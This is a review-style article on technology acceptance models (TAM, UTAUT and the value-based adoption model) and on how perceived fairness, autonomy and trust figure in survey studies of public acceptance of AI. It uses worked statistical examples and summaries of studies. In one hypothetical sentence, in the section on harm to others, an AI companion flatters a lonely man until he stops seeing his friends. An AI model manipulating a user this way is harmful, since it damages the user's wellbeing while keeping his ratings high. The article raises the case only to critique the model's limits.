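# Value-based acceptance models and the place of fairness and autonomy in public judgments of AI

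## What acceptance models measure, and three meanings of "value"

An acceptance model is a statistical model that uses survey answers to explain why people take up, tolerate or reject a technology. Management researchers built the first ones in the 1980s to predict whether office workers would use new software, and researchers in marketing, psychology and political science have since adapted them to many other technologies. One such model, the value-based adoption model (VAM) that Kim, Chan and Gupta published in 2007, explains people's intention to adopt a technology by the overall worth they see in it after weighing its benefits against its sacrifices. Researchers now apply acceptance models to artificial intelligence (AI), and some add questions about whether a system treats people fairly and whether it leaves them free to decide for themselves.

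### The technology acceptance model

American firms spent roughly $11 billion on office automation in 1983, much of it on systems that their staff could ignore. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, Davis (1985) proposed a cheap way to find out in advance which systems staff would not use. Designers would show a prototype to future users, measure how motivated they were to use it, and predict actual use from that.

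The test needed a theory of motivation. Davis took one from the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, who held that beliefs about the consequences of an act shape a person's attitude towards it, and that this attitude, together with a sense of what other people expect, shapes the intention to act. Davis cut the beliefs down to two. Perceived usefulness is how strongly someone believes that a given system "would enhance his or her job performance". Perceived ease of use is how strongly someone believes that using it would take no physical or mental effort. The technology acceptance model (TAM) then consists of four equations:

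- ease of use = design features + error
- usefulness = design features + ease of use + error
- attitude towards using = ease of use + usefulness + error
- actual use = attitude towards using + error

Every term on the right except the error has a weight, which the researcher estimates from the data. Ease of use appears in the second equation because a worker who spends less effort on the software has more left for the job. Design features are missing from the last two equations because Davis assumed they affect use only by changing people's beliefs about the system.

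Fishbein and Ajzen added a person's beliefs into a single sum. Davis gave each belief its own weight, because a single sum could hide the effect of a feature that makes a program more useful but harder to operate. He inferred these weights from patterns in people's answers instead of asking how much each belief mattered to them, because earlier studies suggested that people have little insight into what moves their own judgments and that using their stated weights often makes predictions worse. Most acceptance research has also inferred the weights this way.

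### Constructs, path coefficients and variance explained

Perceived usefulness is a construct, something researchers can't observe directly and instead measure through several survey questions whose answers should rise and fall together. TheoryHub's *perceived ease of use*, an entry in Newcastle University's online catalogue of theories, lists the 1989 version of Davis's ease-of-use scale as six questions with a reliability of 0.94, where 1 would mean that the answers are perfectly consistent with each other.

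A made-up example illustrates the other two terms. Researchers survey several hundred personnel officers about an AI tool that ranks job applications, with answers from 1 to 7. Intention to use the tool averages 4, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average) of 1.5. Usefulness averages 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers estimate a path coefficient of 0.6 from usefulness to intention and one of 0.2 from ease of use to intention. If two officers find the tool equally easy to use, but one rates its usefulness one standard deviation higher, the model predicts that her intention will be 0.6 standard deviations higher. That is a difference of 0.9 of a point, for example 4.9 instead of 4.

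Ease of use can also affect intention indirectly, through usefulness. If the path from ease of use to usefulness is 0.5, an extra standard deviation of ease adds 0.5 to usefulness, which adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to intention, on top of the direct 0.2. An indirect effect like this 0.3, which runs through an intermediate construct, is called mediation.

Variance explained, or R², measures how much the predictors improve on guessing the average. Guessing the average of 4 for every officer gives an average squared error of 2.25. Predictions from the coefficients above lower it to 1.08, a 52% reduction, so R² is 0.52. The remaining error comes from noise and whatever the questionnaire left out. The coefficients describe how answers vary together across respondents. Neither they nor R² can establish cause, and the direction of each arrow comes from the researcher's theory.

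Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, tested his scales for usefulness and ease of use on 152 users of four programs. In one study, people's reported use of a program correlated at 0.63 with usefulness and 0.45 with ease of use. In the other, which asked people to predict their future use, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59. None of these correlations controls for other variables. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), a 14-week study by Davis, Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw, found that usefulness explained more than half of the variance in intentions by the end, while the small effect of ease of use faded. People will apparently put up with awkward software if it does something they need.

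By 2003 TAM had many rivals. In *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) tested eight models on the same data, gathered from four organisations at three points over six months. The models explained between 17% and 53% of the variance in intention. The team then combined them into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), which has four main predictors. Performance expectancy is close to usefulness, and effort expectancy is close to ease of use. Social influence, which Davis had dropped, is whether people who matter to the user think that he or she should use the system. Facilitating conditions, meaning the support available, affect use directly, while the other three affect intention. Gender, age, experience and whether use is voluntary alter the strength of these links. UTAUT explained 69% of the variance in intention on the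 original data and 70% in two new organisations, though critics have objected that it reaches such figures only with those four extra variables.

Both models are still widely used. O'Dea, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Are Technology Acceptance Models still fit for purpose?*, counted 10,743 journal articles from 2018 to 2023 with TAM, UTAUT or "technology acceptance" among their keywords, and the number published rose every year.

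### When somebody else decides to use the system

Davis restricted his model to systems that people operate themselves and "at their own discretion". The personnel officers in the example fit that description, but the applicants do not. Ease of use is irrelevant to an applicant, who never uses the tool, and the gain in job performance belongs to the employer. She has no intention to use it that a survey could measure, because she does not choose whether it processes her application. The psychology behind TAM allowed for this. Davis noted that intentions predict behaviour less well when people have less control over it.

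The model also fits AI poorly when people choose to use it. A clerk can check a spreadsheet's sums, but someone who asks an AI system to recommend a pension plan cannot easily tell whether skewed data or the provider's commercial interest shaped the answer. That person is more like a client hiring an adviser than a worker using a tool, and would naturally ask whether the system is trustworthy, whether its answers can be explained and whether it can be corrected. *What factors contribute to the acceptance of artificial intelligence?* (Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2023) describes one response. Gursoy and colleagues argued in 2019 that TAM and UTAUT suit only non-intelligent technology, and they built a replacement around people's emotions towards AI devices. But this model still predicts whether a customer will use the device or insist on a human.

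Acceptance can take three forms. User acceptance is willingness to operate a system oneself, and usefulness, ease of use and personal cost explain it reasonably well. Delegation acceptance is willingness to let a system make or prepare a decision for or about oneself. Its likely predictors are trust in the system and the organisation that runs it, transparency, explanation and a way to correct mistakes. Societal acceptance is approval of a technology's spread. It depends on how people think the technology affects jobs, public debate, the environment or equality, whether or not they use it themselves. Researchers on nuclear power have long studied societal acceptance, since hardly anyone operates a reactor.

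One person can answer all three differently about the same product. For example, one of the personnel officers might score the ranking tool at 6 out of 7 as a user, because it clears her backlog. When she applies for a job at another firm that uses the same tool, she gives it a 2, because she would much rather have a human read her application. As a citizen, she gives its spread a 3, because she worries that if every employer buys it, the same people will be rejected everywhere. These answers are consistent with each other, but an "acceptance of AI" score that averaged them would be 3.7, which doesn't match her view in any of the three roles.

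Real respondents show similar splits. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, report an Irish study by Cugurullo and Acheampong (2024) whose respondents were largely afraid of AI-driven cars but willing to adopt them as soon as possible. They also report a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 57% of Americans found automated screening of job applicants' CVs unacceptable. The question did not ask respondents to take a particular role. Kelly and colleagues give the everyday example of someone who rejects Amazon on ethical grounds but keeps shopping there.

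### Which kind of acceptance researchers have studied

The two reviews cover different literatures. Kelly and colleagues searched for studies of acceptance, which they defined as intention or willingness to use, buy or try something. From 7,912 records they kept 60 studies with 58,179 participants, all concerning user acceptance. Intention was the most common outcome, measured in 26 studies, while nine measured actual use or system use. Summed across industries, 27 of the 60 studies relied on TAM and 15 on UTAUT, usually with extra constructs, most often attitudes or trust.

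Some of these studies were effectively about delegation. Dieter (2021), for instance, used an extended UTAUT to ask 401 American healthcare consumers about being diagnosed and treated by AI, which is hardly "use" in Davis's sense. The studies mostly left out societal questions. Of the 60 papers, 29 dealt with technology that could seemingly replace human workers, yet only Vu and Lim (2021) included fear of job losses as a predictor. In their data from 28 European countries, acceptance was lower among people who saw a greater threat to jobs.

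Biały and colleagues cover a wider range of work, with 251 studies of public attitudes published between 2011 and 2025. They sort the studies by topic, and a study can count under several topics, so the figures give only a rough idea of how the studies divide among the three kinds of acceptance. Ninety-nine studies (39%) concern AI in general, so they are closest to societal acceptance, although many of them measure trust. Security accounts for 29 studies, public administration for 21 and automated decision-making for 18, and in most of these settings an authority or a company applies AI to other people. Generative AI (16) and autonomous vehicles (10) are closer to ordinary use. Healthcare (26) and education (17) mix the kinds, because doctors and teachers operate systems that make decisions about patients and pupils.

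Biały and colleagues define acceptance as behavioural willingness to use AI, but this definition does not fit much of the research they review. For example, they cite a 2019 survey by Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel in which 67% of respondents in China accepted facial recognition, compared with 50% in the United States, 48% in the United Kingdom and 38% in Germany. Those respondents were mostly judging whether others should use the technology on them. The formal models come largely from research on users, while many of the disputes about fairness and autonomy concern people on whom AI is used.

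Studies of "AI in general" have a further weakness, which Davis's thesis explains. Fishbein and Ajzen had found that a person's attitude to an object predicts broad patterns of behaviour but is a poor guide to specific acts. To predict whether someone will buy a colour television within a year, a researcher should ask about buying one within a year rather than about televisions in general. Opinions of AI are vaguer still, particularly as 38 of the 60 studies reviewed by Kelly and colleagues did not define AI for participants.

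### Perceived value, perceived ethical quality and personal values

The word "value" has a similar problem because this literature uses it in three senses. The personnel officer and her ranking tool can illustrate each one.

Perceived value is a person's overall judgment of a technology's worth. Suppose the tool saves the officer a day a week, requires a licence fee and some weeks of training, and occasionally causes a good candidate to be overlooked. Its perceived value is how far she thinks it is worth having, given all of this. A survey might ask whether she agrees that "the tool is worth the time and money we put into it". This is the "value" in VAM. It is not a specifically moral judgment, so she could give the tool the highest rating and still think it unjust.

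Perceived ethical quality is how well she thinks the tool meets ethical standards such as fairness, respect for autonomy, privacy and accountability. The survey would ask whether she thinks applicants from all backgrounds get the same chance, or whether she can overrule the ranking. She may be wrong about the tool, which is one reason a high score does not settle whether anyone ought to accept it.

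Personal values are the lasting principles that she holds regardless of the technology, such as equality, security or self-direction. A question measuring them would not mention AI. It might ask how important it is to her that everybody has equal opportunities in life, which she could have answered before the tool arrived.

A headline such as "values drive acceptance of AI" could therefore mean that people use what they find worthwhile, that they favour systems they consider fair, or that egalitarians and traditionalists differ in their acceptance of AI. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a German study of automated decisions in public administration (Aljuneidi and colleagues, 2024, reviewed by Biały and colleagues) found that more detailed explanations made decisions seem fairer but did not change people's willingness to use the system again.

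The link between personal values and perceived ethical quality can also be surprising. In a Dutch study from 2020, also in that review, Araujo and colleagues found that people who believed more strongly in economic equality rated automated decision-making as both fairer and more useful. Perhaps egalitarians rate it more highly because they compare it with biased human officials, but a correlation in a single survey cannot show that.

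Fairness appears only once in the 60 user studies among the constructs that Kelly and colleagues list as additions to the standard models, as "procedural fairness" in a TAM study of customer service. A path model can test whether perceived fairness raises perceived value or affects acceptance in some other way, but only if the questionnaire measures fairness and value separately. An item such as "this is a good system" could reflect either.

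## How benefits and sacrifices add up to perceived value

The central claim of the value-based adoption model (VAM) is that perceived value drives acceptance. Fairness can affect acceptance through perceived value only if this claim is true. Kim, Chan and Gupta (2007) developed the model in *Value-based Adoption of Mobile Internet* for people browsing the web on their phones, but the idea of weighing benefits against sacrifices comes from research on shopping.

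### What shoppers mean by value

In *Consumer Perceptions of Price, Quality, and Value*, Zeithaml (1988) studied what people mean when they call a product good value, using fruit and tomato drinks as the example. She spoke to managers at a company that makes them, ran a focus group and interviewed 30 women in depth in three American metropolitan areas. Many of the women agreed on the signs of a good juice, such as purity, but they differed considerably about value. Some meant a low price or a special offer. Others meant anything they wanted from the product, such as a drink their children would finish. Some meant the quality they got for the price, and some counted everything, including how many glasses a can of frozen juice makes and how much goes to waste.

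Zeithaml combined these answers by defining perceived value as a consumer's "overall assessment of the utility of a product", based on what she thinks she gets and gives. She gives time, energy and effort as well as money. Some shoppers spend hours clipping coupons and driving between shops, so for them anything that cuts the price adds value. Others pay extra for home delivery because they value their time more than the money.

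Two of Zeithaml's other observations fit the model that grew out of her work less well. First, most of the women did not weigh benefits against sacrifices. They bought a brand they trusted, or took a coupon as proof of a bargain without checking other brands' prices. Zeithaml expected more careful weighing for expensive or complicated products, and when people have the time and information for it. Second, the meaning of value changed with the moment of judgment. In the shop it often meant price, in the kitchen how easy the drink was to prepare, and at the table whether the children drank it. A questionnaire that people fill in once captures only one of these moments.

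### Why mobile internet needed a new model

When Kim and colleagues wrote, mobile internet was growing fast, but in many countries its adoption rate was very low compared with that of desktop internet, although both offered essentially the same services. They argued that the technology acceptance model (TAM), the obvious tool for studying this gap, had been developed around a different kind of user. Most people who adopted spreadsheets and word processors were employees who used them for work, and their employers paid. People who sign up for mobile internet mostly do so for personal purposes and pay for it themselves, so they are consumers as well as users.

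TAM has no term for what the user pays. A worker in Davis's studies who found a program useful and easy to use might have no other reason to hesitate, but a phone owner can find mobile internet useful and easy to use and still decide that it isn't worth the monthly charge. Kim and colleagues therefore turned to theories of consumer choice from economics and marketing, which assume that people choose whatever offers them the most value. In their test on mobile internet, perceived value was a main determinant of people's intention to adopt it, and the other beliefs influenced intention through perceived value.

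### The two equations

VAM has two benefits and two sacrifices. The benefits are usefulness, much as in TAM, and enjoyment, which is how pleasant the technology is to use whatever comes of it. The sacrifices are technicality, meaning the technical trouble and effort of using it, and perceived fee, meaning how expensive it seems. The model can then be written as two equations:

- perceived value = (a × usefulness) + (b × enjoyment) + (c × technicality) + (d × perceived fee) + error
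- intention to adopt = (e × perceived value) + error

The letters are path coefficients. VAM predicts that *a*, *b* and *e* are positive and that *c* and *d* are negative.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that researchers survey people who have tried an AI language tutor, and estimate weights of 0.35 for usefulness, 0.30 for enjoyment, −0.20 for technicality and −0.15 for the fee. One learner finds the tutor more useful than the average respondent does, by one standard deviation. She enjoys it half a standard deviation more than average, finds it one standard deviation more troublesome to operate, and thinks it about as expensive as everyone else does. Her scores are +1, +0.5, +1 and 0, so the model predicts:

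- perceived value = (0.35 × 1) + (0.30 × 0.5) − (0.20 × 1) − (0.15 × 0) = 0.30

If the path from perceived value to intention is 0.70, her predicted intention is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 standard deviations above the average, or about a third of a point on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the company fixed whatever she finds troublesome, so that her technicality score fell to 0, her perceived value would rise to 0.50 and her predicted intention to 0.35.

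The 0 for the fee means that she thinks the tutor is as expensive as other respondents do, not that it is free. The 0.30 is also relative. The scale has no point at which benefits and sacrifices balance, so a positive score does not show that the benefits are greater. If nearly everybody surveyed thinks the tutor is a waste of money, a learner at 0.30 may think so too, just a little less strongly.

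The model predicts the same intention however she reaches her perceived value score. A second learner who enjoys the tutor one standard deviation more than average, and is average in everything else, also gets 0.30 for perceived value and 0.21 for intention. This follows from the model's strongest assumption, that benefits and sacrifices affect intention only through perceived value. Researchers can test the assumption by adding a direct path from usefulness to intention, for example. If VAM is right, that path should be close to zero once perceived value is in the equation.

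The first equation also assumes that benefits and sacrifices add up. Some of the marketing researchers Zeithaml cites instead treated value as the ratio of a product's attributes to its price. On that view, an extra feature adds more value to a cheap app than to an expensive one, whereas in VAM it adds the same amount to both. A good fit would not show that people actually add up benefits and sacrifices. People who simply like the tutor might, for that reason, call it useful, fun and cheap. Their answers would produce much the same coefficients as those of people who had carefully weighed the pros and cons, and Zeithaml's interviews suggest that people of the first sort are common.

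### How well the model fits AI products

The most direct comparison of VAM with its rivals is in Sohn and Kwon (2020), *Technology acceptance theories and factors influencing artificial Intelligence-based intelligent products*. They surveyed 378 people about products with AI built into them and fitted four models to the answers: VAM, TAM, UTAUT and the theory of planned behaviour, which explains intention by attitude, other people's expectations and how much control a person has. VAM did best. Sohn and Kwon then pooled the factors from all four models and compared how much each influenced the intention to buy. Enjoyment had the most influence, followed by subjective norms, the theory of planned behaviour's term for other people's expectations.

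VAM performed best of the models compared, but it leaves out subjective norms, the second most influential factor in the same data. Sohn and Kwon also found that people were judging the product that contained the AI, and hardly the AI itself. They explained that enjoyment was important because the products were highly innovative but of "minimal practical value", so buyers were mostly interested in the technology for its own sake. That description does not fit a chatbot that students use to write and revise, so the order of the benefits may well be different there.

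Al-Abdullatif and Alsubaie (2024), in *ChatGPT in Learning*, applied the model to such a case. In November 2023 they surveyed 676 university students in Saudi Arabia (84% women, 92% undergraduates). They kept usefulness, enjoyment and fees but replaced the original model's technicality with perceived risk. Usefulness and enjoyment both raised the perceived value of ChatGPT, fees lowered it, and perceived value strongly predicted the intention to use it. The fee result makes sense even though the basic version was free, because the more advanced GPT-4 required a subscription.

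The students also answered ten questions about AI literacy, meaning how well they understood AI and could use and judge it. Those with higher literacy found ChatGPT more useful and more enjoyable, and saw more value in it overall. They also scored higher on perceived fees, which count against value in the model, so knowing more about AI need not make every term of the first equation more favourable.

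Shen, Sa and Han (2024), in *Continued use of artificial intelligence coaching services*, used the model under its other name, the value-based acceptance model. They surveyed 320 people in South Korea who had done at least one half-hour session of sport, mainly fitness or golf, with an AI coach that tracks players' movements through motion sensors and corrects them. Usefulness and enjoyment raised perceived value, cost lowered it, and perceived value predicted the intention to keep using the service. Complexity, which they used in place of technicality, had no significant effect.

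The model fit the data from this survey only moderately well. Fit measures how closely a model reproduces the correlations among the answers. Shen and colleagues' model scored 0.90 on one common index, where 1 is perfect, and 0.080 on another, where 0 is perfect. These scores met the thresholds they had chosen, 0.90 and 0.10. Some other acceptance studies use stricter limits of 0.95 and 0.08. The model would have missed the first of these and exactly met the second.

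Kim's (2025) Korean doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Generative AI Service Characteristics, Perceived Usefulness, and Perceived Sacrifice*, also applies the value-based acceptance model to ChatGPT users, with satisfaction as an outcome. Satisfaction is a more natural outcome to study than adoption when people already use a product.

### When sacrifices stop counting

Usefulness and enjoyment raised perceived value in both the student survey and the coaching survey, and financial cost lowered it in both. Non-monetary sacrifices had less consistent effects. Complexity did not affect perceived value among users of AI coaches, and perceived risk did not affect it among the Saudi students.

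Other studies have found that such sacrifices do lower perceived value. In *Exploring Determinants of Smartwatch Diffusion Using a Value Adoption Model*, Song, Park and Lee (2018) tested a version of VAM with three benefits (practical, pleasurable and social) and three sacrifices (difficulty of use, unreliable performance and financial burden). All three sacrifices lowered perceived value in their 323 responses. The social benefit, the idea that a smartwatch improves the wearer's image, was the only factor that did not have the expected effect. Shen and colleagues themselves cite two earlier studies of AI applications and platforms in which complexity reduced perceived value.

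There are at least three possible explanations for the missing effects. The simplest is that the coaching survey included only people who had already used an AI coach. People who found the service too complicated had probably given up on it or never started, so they were less likely to be in the sample. A survey of non-users might have found that complexity matters a great deal.

Al-Abdullatif and Alsubaie suggest that people get used to risks. Their students see the benefits of ChatGPT as soon as it answers, while a privacy breach or a biased response seems remote to anyone who has not suffered one. Students with some experience may also feel able to manage the risks.

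A third explanation comes from medicine. *Beyond privacy calculus*, on the acceptance of therapeutic brain-computer interfaces in China, proposes that patients with a serious condition may stop treating effort, privacy risk and possible side effects as burdens and see them instead as a necessary investment in getting better. The paper calls this "cost desensitization". If this happens, a weak link between sacrifice and perceived value may only show that the patient has no good alternative, not that the sacrifice is small.

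The path coefficient from risk to perceived value measures only whether people who see more risk also see less value. It would be zero if all respondents thought the risk was severe and used the product anyway, so a zero doesn't show that a product team can leave the risks alone.

### Whether everything runs through perceived value

Newer studies have combined VAM with other constructs, and some of their results cast doubt on the second equation. In *Factors influencing intention to use AI in business decision making*, Naji, Alzoraiki and colleagues (2026) merged VAM with TAM and surveyed 210 professionals in Malaysia's financial industry. They dropped the fee, because money matters less to people whose employer pays, and added attitude, the general favourable or unfavourable feeling that Davis included in his original model. The merged model explained 74% of the variance in intention.

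Usefulness, ease of use and enjoyment all raised perceived value, as VAM predicts. VAM also treats perceived value as the last step before intention, but here its direct effect on intention was not significant. Perceived value instead affected attitude (path coefficient 0.675), which in turn affected intention (0.773). Multiplying the two gives a substantial indirect effect of about 0.52.

People may first decide whether an AI tool is worth having, then come to like it, and then intend to use it. Or "this tool is worth the effort" and "using this tool is a good idea" may be nearly the same question, and their shared effect may show up under attitude because its wording is closer to intention. A survey at a single point in time cannot easily separate these explanations. The study also used a convenience sample, recruited partly through respondents' own contacts, and half of the respondents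 worked in financial technology firms, where people probably already think well of AI.

In the largest of these surveys, *Exploring the impact of patients' risk-benefit and knowledge perceptions on trust*, Alipanahzadeh, Eikefjord and Korbmacher (2026) recruited 1,000 members of the public online and kept the 961 who passed attention checks. The questions were about AI tools that read medical images such as mammograms. Patients do not operate these tools, so the study uses "intention to use" to mean willingness to let clinicians use the tools on them, which is a form of delegation acceptance.

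Alipanahzadeh and colleagues started from an earlier value-based model for health AI, which has perceived benefit and perceived risk as its two sides, and added knowledge of AI and trust. Trust here means confidence that the tools are accurate, reliable and suitable. The estimated paths were:

| From | To trust | To intention, directly | To intention, through trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
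| Perceived benefit | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Perceived risk | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The path from trust to intention was 0.49. The fourth column multiplies each belief's path to trust by 0.49, and the last column adds the belief's direct path to intention. About half of each belief's effect therefore runs through trust. Perceived benefit has more than twice the effect of perceived risk, even though a mistake in this setting could mean a missed cancer. Adding trust to the model raised the variance explained from 68% to 74%.

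Perceived benefit and trust correlated at 0.81, and trust and intention at 0.84. These high correlations need careful interpretation. One of the listed benefits is better diagnostic accuracy, and trust includes confidence in the tool's accuracy, so someone who believes the tool is accurate will score high on both. The direction of influence is also uncertain. People may trust the tools because they see benefits in them, or believe in the benefits because they already trust their hospital.

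The model is good at predicting who is more willing than others, but the variance explained doesn't show whether people accept the tools. It would be the same if everyone's willingness were a point lower. On a scale from 1 to 6, respondents' average intention was 3.21, slightly below the midpoint of 3.5, while perceived benefit averaged 3.97.

The survey also had no questions on perceived value. Its model links benefit and risk directly to trust and intention, and "value" is a name for the weighing assumed to happen in between. The study therefore supports the broad idea, which few would dispute, that people who see more benefit and less risk are more willing. It cannot support VAM's distinctive claim that all other factors have their effect through a single overall judgment of worth. Many papers cite Kim and colleagues as their source, but only those that measure perceived value separately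 can test that claim.

### Harm to other people

The first equation includes only what the user gains or gives up. The personnel officer with the AI tool for ranking job applicants spends money and weeks of training on it and puts up with some frustration. The equation leaves out the harm to an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects, because that harm does not fall on the officer.

Suppose she can choose between two versions of the tool. They are equally useful, pleasant, troublesome and expensive, but she knows that one of them marks down applicants from a poor part of town. Her four scores are the same for both, so VAM predicts the same perceived value and the same intention. If she refuses the discriminating version, that goes into the error term with random noise.

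This result does not follow from Zeithaml's definition, which leaves open what people count as benefits and sacrifices. These can involve other people. The mothers Zeithaml interviewed counted their children's appreciation as part of what they got from a carton of juice. So a researcher could add harm to applicants as a fifth term in the equation. If the term had a weight of −0.10 and the officer scored two standard deviations above average on it, perceived value would fall from 0.30 to 0.10, and intention from 0.21 to 0.07.

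However, the new term would measure how much the harm bothers the officer, not how much harm there is. An officer who does not care about the applicants would score low on it even if the tool rejected exactly the same people. A weight close to zero across the whole sample would show that users ignore the harm when judging the tool's value, but it would be a poor reason to think the harm is unimportant.

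Adding a term also treats the harm as one more sacrifice that a large enough benefit can offset. In this example, a further rise in usefulness of 0.57 standard deviations would cancel the 0.20 that the harm took away. Some people do think this way, but others regard discrimination as a reason to rule the tool out however much time it saves, and a weighted sum cannot represent a veto. Such a person could consistently say that the tool is well worth the money and that she will not use it. VAM cannot account for this answer because it sends every influence through perceived value.

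Researchers who apply the model to AI have mostly fitted ethical concerns into its existing categories of benefits and sacrifices. *Determinants of intention to use generative AI fitness assistants* lists the sacrifices as the effort of learning, worries about privacy and the risk of wrong advice, all of which fall on the person exercising. For Song and colleagues, fairness means a fair price, which buyers judge by comparing it with past prices and with what other customers pay. Alipanahzadeh and colleagues mention fairness, bias and the loss of human oversight as public concerns about diagnostic AI, but they ask respondents about risk in general, such as how likely and how severe the problems could be. Respondents who think the tools are unjust can therefore only report that they are risky. The study also counts greater transparency as a benefit.

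Users can be wronged without perceiving any sacrifice. The company behind a golf coaching app might sell recordings of its customers' movements without telling them. A customer who never finds out perceives no sacrifice, so her perceived value stays high. An AI companion might flatter a lonely man so skilfully that he stops seeing his friends, and he might still rate it as useful, enjoyable and cheap. The model would correctly predict that he will keep using it.

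Kim and colleagues wanted to know why people were not signing up for mobile internet, and it is sensible to explain that by how people weigh their own benefits against their own costs. Leaving out harm to others weakens the model's predictions only if such harm changes what people do. Researchers can test whether it does by measuring perceived fairness or respect for autonomy alongside the usual benefits and sacrifices. But any survey of users can miss harm to others. A patient whose own scans the tool reads well could correctly rate it high on benefit and low on risk, while the tool misses tumours in people who were rare in its training data.

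## How ethical perceptions are added to the model and tested

Researchers who add fairness or autonomy to an acceptance model choose its place in the model before they see any data. Four choices are common, and the tool that ranks job applicants can illustrate them.

| Place of fairness | Path in the model | What someone might think |
|---|---|---|
| Part of perceived value | fairness → perceived value → acceptance | "A biased ranking is a bad ranking, so the tool is worth less." |
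| Source of trust | fairness → trust → acceptance | "It treats people evenly, so I can rely on it." |
| Direct influence | fairness → acceptance | "It's well worth the money, but it's unjust and I don't want it." |
| Expected effect on society | expected fairness of a world with the tool → acceptance | "If every employer used it, hiring would become fairer." |

A model can include several of these paths at once, but it can't show a path that it leaves out. If the only path researchers draw from fairness leads to trust, they will attribute any effect of fairness to trust.

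### Fairness as part of the overall judgment

Energy researchers had to deal with fairness early, because people who live beside a wind farm or a hydrogen station bear its risks whether or not they use what it produces. In a framework that Huijts, Molin and Steg published in 2012, a citizen's attitude to an energy technology depends on its perceived costs, risks and benefits, on feelings and trust, and on two kinds of fairness. Procedural fairness concerns how the decision was made, for example whether anybody listened to residents. Distributive fairness concerns who gets the benefits and the drawbacks. Attitude is an overall evaluation, so it plays roughly the same role as perceived value in VAM, but here a resident who loses nothing herself can still rate a project lower because the council pushed it through.

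Huijts, Molin and van Wee (2014), in *Hydrogen fuel station acceptance*, tested a model based on this framework separately on Dutch supporters and opponents of hydrogen stations. The three strongest influences on the intention to act in favour of a station were personal norm (a felt moral obligation to act), positive feelings and the technology's perceived effects. For the intention to act against one, they were personal norm, negative feelings and trust in the industry. Fairness was not among the three strongest influences on either intention.

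Perceived unfairness may still have mattered through its effect on feelings. In *The emotional dimensions of energy projects* (2018), Huijts surveyed 271 people who lived within 1.4 kilometres of the first public hydrogen station in the Netherlands, which the organisers had planned without involving them. Perceived unfairness, procedural more than distributive, explained how angry people were. Distributive unfairness was the strongest predictor of fear, ahead of perceived safety. If unfairness makes people angry and afraid, and these feelings make them oppose a project, a ranking of the strongest influences on opposition can include the feelings but omit the unfairness that caused them.

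Some models of AI acceptance place ethics a step earlier, where it affects people's beliefs about the technology itself. Shao, Nah and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding User Attitudes Towards AI-Enabled Technologies*, added perceived AI ethics to TAM and surveyed 1,252 people across the United States. Perceived ethics mediated between self-efficacy, which is people's confidence in their own abilities, and the technological factors, and this led to a more positive attitude. This result makes it harder to treat a perceived ethics score as a measure of how ethical AI is, because people's confidence in their abilities does not make an algorithm fairer. If self-efficacy raises the score, part of the score reflects the respondent.

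*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) includes both perceived benefits and trust in its model. The study surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who use chatbots for emotional support, and asked whether the chatbot made prejudiced assumptions about their background, gender or sexual orientation. Perceived bias lowered perceived benefits (path coefficient −0.297) and trust (−0.111), while perceived benefits raised use (0.476). The indirect effect of bias on use through benefits is therefore −0.297 × 0.476 = −0.141, which is most of the total indirect effect of −0.180. So bias mainly made these users see the chatbot as less helpful, and secondarily as less trustworthy.

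That survey measures bias against the respondent, which people can easily weigh among their own gains and losses. The study doesn't show that users would also give a lower rating to a chatbot that treated them well but stereotyped someone else.

### Fairness and trust

If fairness works through trust, it matters to people mostly as a sign that they can rely on a system they cannot check. Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust and ethics in AI*, looked for a link between fairness and trust in an online survey of 525 Americans about smart speakers, voice assistants and similar products. They distinguished functionality trust, the belief that the technology works well, from human-like trust, the belief that it is honest and cares about its users. They first accounted for age, gender, education and income, then for people's general readiness to trust others and institutions, then for familiarity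 with the products. Last, they added seven ethical requirements from the European Commission's expert group on AI, including fairness and human agency.

The seven requirements together explained an extra 2% of the variance in human-like trust and 6% in functionality trust. The coefficients for fairness (−0.08 and 0.03) and human agency (0.09 and 0.06) were not statistically significant. Of the seven, only concern for society and the environment predicted human-like trust (0.10), and only technical robustness and accountability predicted functionality trust (0.12 each). Trust in the government, corporations and big technology companies was a much stronger predictor of both, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.20.

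Choung and colleagues asked how important each requirement is in the design of AI, not how well AI meets it, so their results do not show that people trust unfair AI as much as fair AI. Two people might both call fairness extremely important, though one thinks voice assistants are fair and the other thinks they are very biased. They would give the same answer but presumably differ in trust. An importance rating is closer to a personal value than to perceived ethical quality.

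The coefficients are also small because the ratings overlap. People who rated one requirement as important tended to rate the others as important too, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.70. Taken alone, the fairness rating correlates at 0.24 with human-like trust and 0.35 with functionality trust. But it shares most of this association with the other six ratings, and a regression coefficient reflects only what each rating adds to the others.

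### A direct path to acceptance

A direct path from fairness to acceptance lets fairness change acceptance while perceived value stays the same. This is the closest this type of model comes to representing someone who finds a tool worth the money but refuses it anyway, although it still treats the refusal as a matter of degree.

The Multi-Dimensional Ethical AI Adoption Model (MEAAM) links 13 ethical constructs directly to two outcomes: operational adoption, where a hospital has built AI into its daily work, and systemic adoption, where AI is part of the whole institution's strategy. Muzumdar, Muley and colleagues (2025) tested the model in *Ethical AI in the Healthcare Sector* with a survey of 372 people, mostly hospital staff and managers with some patients. They report coefficients for operational and systemic adoption of 0.30 and 0.25 respectively for justice and fairness, and 0.31 and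 0.26 for freedom and autonomy.

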